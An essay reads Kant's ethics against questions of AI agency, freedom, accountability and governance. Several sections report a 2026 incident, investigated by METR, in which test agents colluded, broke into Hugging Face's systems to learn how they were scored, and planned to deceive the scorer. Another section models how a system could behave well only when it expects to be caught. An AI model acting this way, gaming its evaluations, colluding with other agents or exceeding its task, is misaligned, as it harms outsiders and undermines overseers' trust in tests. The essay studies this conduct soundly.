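The first question is useful only if "on principles" means something fairly modest, that the system has general policies which it applies to new cases and can revise. If we also required the system to adopt those policies freely in Kant's full sense, we would already be assuming that the moral law can move it, because Kant thought that only this law reveals freedom to us.

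Some people think that no current system passes even the modest test. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers usually explain actions by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. It suggests that they therefore lack the basic features of genuine agency. If so, blaming them would be a mistake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) observes that a hurricane that kills someone is bad, but that when a rational agent knowingly and willingly kills someone, we also call it wrong. Even if AI agents are no more blameworthy than hurricanes, people would still need to protect themselves from the harm these systems could do.

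A rational being without personality is more worrying. Kant denied that human beings are diabolical, on the ground that their moral predisposition makes the moral law an incentive for them (6:36). That ground doesn't apply to a being that lacks the predisposition, and nothing else in Kant's account would stop such a being from having other people's agony as its highest aim.

A rational being without personality, for which the moral law is no incentive, would not be evil in Kant's strict sense. Its will would be morally neutral, so it would not be guilty, but it could still do harm. It might even learn which acts people consider wrong and pursue them, as Armstrong's anti-agent pursues the opposite of someone else's plans. On Kant's account, a human wrongdoer normally prefers to get what he wants without wronging anyone if he can, whereas this being has no such preference and will do whatever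 is slightly more convenient.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. It argues that systems that are capable agents but lack moral autonomy would not be persons in the Kantian tradition, and would also be more dangerous because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own. It infers that people have two reasons not to build them. The comparison is fair, but systems with moral autonomy would not be especially safe either, since Kant thought that every human being has moral autonomy and is nevertheless evil.

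If the moral law can move a machine, Kant's account of human evil is the natural guide to how it might go wrong. It might deal honestly with people as long as honesty did not keep it from getting something it wanted more. Whether this counts as putting *self-love* first depends on how we read Kant. On the wide reading that Louden and Formosa defend, self-love covers any end that does not hold for everyone, so the goal of winning at Go would count. If self-love means a concern for one's own happiness, a machine that feels nothing has none, and we would need another name for what it puts first. Malice remains possible, but on Formosa's explanation it comes from humiliated self-conceit, and there is no obvious reason to expect that in a machine.

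On Kant's account, a machine may have to feel something for the moral law to move it, since he described respect for that law as a feeling, though an unusual one. *Artificial Persons* (2026) uses the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that an AI system could in principle have rational autonomy without being sentient, or able to feel anything. Rational autonomy here is roughly the ability to decide for oneself what to value and how to live. Even if the argument succeeds, such a system could decide to value only paperclips, because it could choose its own values without being moved by a law that limits them.

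### Whether current systems are free or accountable

Kant's vocabulary can mislead people who ask whether AI systems are free. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tobias Schlicht notes that for Kant, calling a being "intelligent" meant considering it free and capable of self-determination. Engineers who call a language model intelligent usually mean only that it does certain tasks well, so their use of the word doesn't imply that the model is free. Schönecker's chapter in the same book is subtitled "Why Practical Reason Cannot Be Artificial".

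The best case for freedom in machines comes from List (2025) rather than Kant. *Can AI systems have free will?* proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. Following Daniel Dennett, List argues that we should judge whether a system meets them by how well we can explain its behaviour when we treat it as an agent that chooses. Being made of mindless parts doesn't rule a system out, since humans are made of mindless cells.

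List does not claim that any current system has free will, though he mentions a 2025 paper by Frank Martela that does claim this for agents built on language models. But a system could meet all three of List's conditions and still be like the being in Kant's footnote. A poisoner with no moral sense has goals, could act otherwise, and controls what he does. List's conditions therefore help answer the first question in the decision tree but not the second.

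The case against treating AI systems as Kantian moral agents comes mostly from Kantians. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives written by their programmers, usually to please the user. When a system does the right thing, its conduct agrees with duty, as a prudent merchant's fair prices do, but it does not act *from* duty and cannot choose to act otherwise. Sanwoolu (2025) agrees, arguing that machines lack negative freedom, because their design and training data determine what they do, and positive freedom, because they cannot give themselves a law.

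The argument about negative freedom proves too much. Kant thought that natural causes also explain everything human beings do, when we regard their actions as events. He still held them responsible, whatever their upbringing had made of them. If a bad childhood does not show that a man is unfree, a bad training run does not by itself show that a machine is. It is also inaccurate to say that programmers write a language model's conduct into it, since they train it and are often surprised by the result. (This doesn't help the case for freedom much. The maker of a car's brakes may be surprised when they fail.)

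The argument about positive freedom is stronger. For Kant, we learn through our awareness of the moral law that we are free, as the man threatened with the gallows does when he admits that he could refuse to lie. A language model asked about the same case might reply that it could refuse because it ought to. But it learned from the writing of people who have this awareness, and it would probably give the same answer whether or not it had any itself. So we have no good Kantian grounds for holding current systems accountable. We cannot be certain that they are not accountable, but the burden of proof lies with people who say they are.

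Sanwoolu still thinks Kant can be useful to engineers. She proposes that a machine that is not a moral agent could form maxims and test whether everyone could act on them. She prefers the universal law formula because Kant's other formulas refer more directly to a rational will. She also suggests that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can do part of practical judgement by picking out morally relevant facts. At best, this approach would produce conduct that agrees with duty. That would be a considerable achievement, but by Kant's standard it would leave open what the machine would do if acting against duty served its goals better.

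### Agents that wanted to know how a test was scored

A recent incident shows how hard it is to place real systems on the tree. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

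The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt anybody. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in learning about the scorer, the program they expected to mark their work, and that this was the main motive for roughly 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. In 21 cases, the agents' reasons included helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the figures are rough. The agents also worried about a check on how they had reached their answers, which OpenAI had not put in place.

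Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this seldom limited what they did. One observed that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part, and one avoided damaging Hugging Face's machines while continuing to use stolen access. A handful thought about telling a human, but none did.

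Kant's categories help us separate the harm from the motive, which gives us reason not to describe the attack as hatred of humanity. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that any agent had an intrinsically bad final goal, and a passing score is harmless in itself. Kant's idea of a reversed order of incentives also fits the agent that decided to continue, since it mentioned a constraint and then let something else outweigh it. Kant also warned that sympathy agrees with duty only by accident. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others. We might admire that in a different setting, but here it gave the others information about how to cheat on the test.

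But the same categories can mislead. Saying that an agent ranked the moral law below its score assumes that the moral law was an incentive for it at all. An agent without personality, in Kant's sense, could also represent a rule, note that its plan broke the rule, and carry on. We cannot tell from METR's evidence which of these happened. The rule the agents mentioned most often was also the scope of their task, not the moral law. A test's scope could permit something wrong or forbid something harmless, so disregarding it is not the same as disregarding morality, although breaking into another company's systems plainly violated both.

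Kant also assumed that we know who the wrongdoer is, since he attributed one supreme maxim to each person. Many of these agents were copies of the same model, so we might attribute a maxim to the individual copy, to the model, or to the whole group. If copies of one model made different decisions, as seems likely, it is hard to attribute a single supreme maxim to the model. And if we concentrate on the agents' wickedness, we may pay less attention to the people who gave them impossible tasks and a way to communicate with one another.

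### What good behaviour reveals

Kant's distinction between lawful conduct and a good maxim suggests that we cannot infer a machine's goals from its good behaviour during a test. Suppose a system values a successful deception at 10 points and being caught at −100. If it estimates the chance of being caught at *p*, the deception is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The system will therefore behave well in every test where it estimates the chance of detection at 10 per cent or more. If it later estimates the chance at 5 per cent, the deception is worth 4.5 points, and it will deceive.

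We do not need Kant's theory of freedom to see this, and his version of the point is too strong for machines. He thought that people cannot be sure of their own deepest maxim, either from direct awareness or from how they have lived (6:51). On his view, no experience could reveal it, because adopting it is not an event in time. If a machine makes no such timeless choice, its disposition is an ordinary fact about it, which may be hard to discover but is not hidden in principle.

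Unlike with a shopkeeper, researchers can also run the same copy of a machine many times, change one detail of its situation, and read its written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 records of such reasoning. Many agents planned openly to deceive the scorer, apparently because they assumed that it would see their actions but not their reasoning. The records therefore revealed much more than the agents' conduct alone would have, though they might reveal less if agents learned to expect that somebody was reading them.

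### Whether training can change a heart

In Kant's terms, a liar who becomes truthful to protect his reputation has changed his practices but not his heart (6:47-48). Over the years he may come to think of himself as virtuous. Kant complained that people usually fight their vices one at a time without addressing their common root.

Some training closely resembles the liar's improvement. Developers reward a model for answers that appear honest to a human or automated scorer, and the model gives more honest answers. It may have learned to be honest, or only to get a good score. The July agents behaved as if they had learned only to get a good score, but METR did not investigate how their behaviour arose in training.

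Kant associated gradual change with habits and sudden change with the heart, but this pairing does not hold for machines. Training consists of many small adjustments, yet in emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of examples altered how some models behaved in unrelated conversations. This is closer to a change in underlying disposition than to the acquisition of a single vice, so training may change more than habits. If small adjustments can make a general disposition worse, they can presumably also make one better.

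Neither kind of training is a change of heart in Kant's sense, because he thought that people must make themselves good to deserve credit for it. He also thought that a change of heart restores an existing incentive, respect for the moral law, to its proper place rather than supplying a new one. He wrote that human beings have never lost this respect and that, if they could lose it, they could never get it back (6:46). Moral education works, on his view, because the predisposition is already there. He recommended showing young people examples of good conduct and letting them look for impure motives in it. A machine without personality could become very good at detecting impure motives this way, but it would not gain respect for the moral law.

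Who deserves credit for a machine's good values doesn't matter for safety. Kant thought no one could give another person a settled concern for others, but if an engineer somehow gave one to a machine, we would be glad even if the machine had earned no praise. Kant's account is still useful for asking whether training has changed what a machine puts first or only what it does while the present rewards last. To find out, we would have to look at cases where these two changes would lead to different behavior, such as when the machine believes that nobody is scoring it.

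### Governing agents that are not good

If nobody can be sure of making machines good, Kant's passage on a nation of devils may seem the more hopeful text. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) starts from Kant's distinction between legality, which concerns the external conditions under which agents interact, and morality, which concerns their inner motives. Laws, audits and locks belong to legality, and they can work even if nobody has determined what a machine's motives are or whether it has any.

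Kant's devils, however, obey the law because each wants to survive and none is strong enough to ignore the rest. Artificial agents may not share these reasons. A machine much more powerful than everybody else would have no reason to support a police force, and a machine that did not care about its own future would not fear one. In July, some agents that had little chance of completing their own tasks agreed to risky experiments that could end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. Threatening such agents with failure would do little to deter them.

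The agents also created something like a constitution. METR describes rules for sharing resources, a way to veto proposals, and signatures to prevent agents from impersonating one another. The rules sometimes restrained the agents. When one asked whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. But most of the time the rules helped the agents work together on an attack against people who had no say in those rules.

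Kant's argument was not meant to protect outsiders. A constitution protects devils from one another because each has to take account of what the others could do to him. In the *Religion*, Kant remarked that states with their own laws still remain constantly ready for war with each other (6:34). A legal order for artificial agents could protect outsiders only by giving them some power over the agents, such as the power to shut the agents out or switch them off. Hugging Face used such a power on 13 July, when it locked out the agents that were still running.
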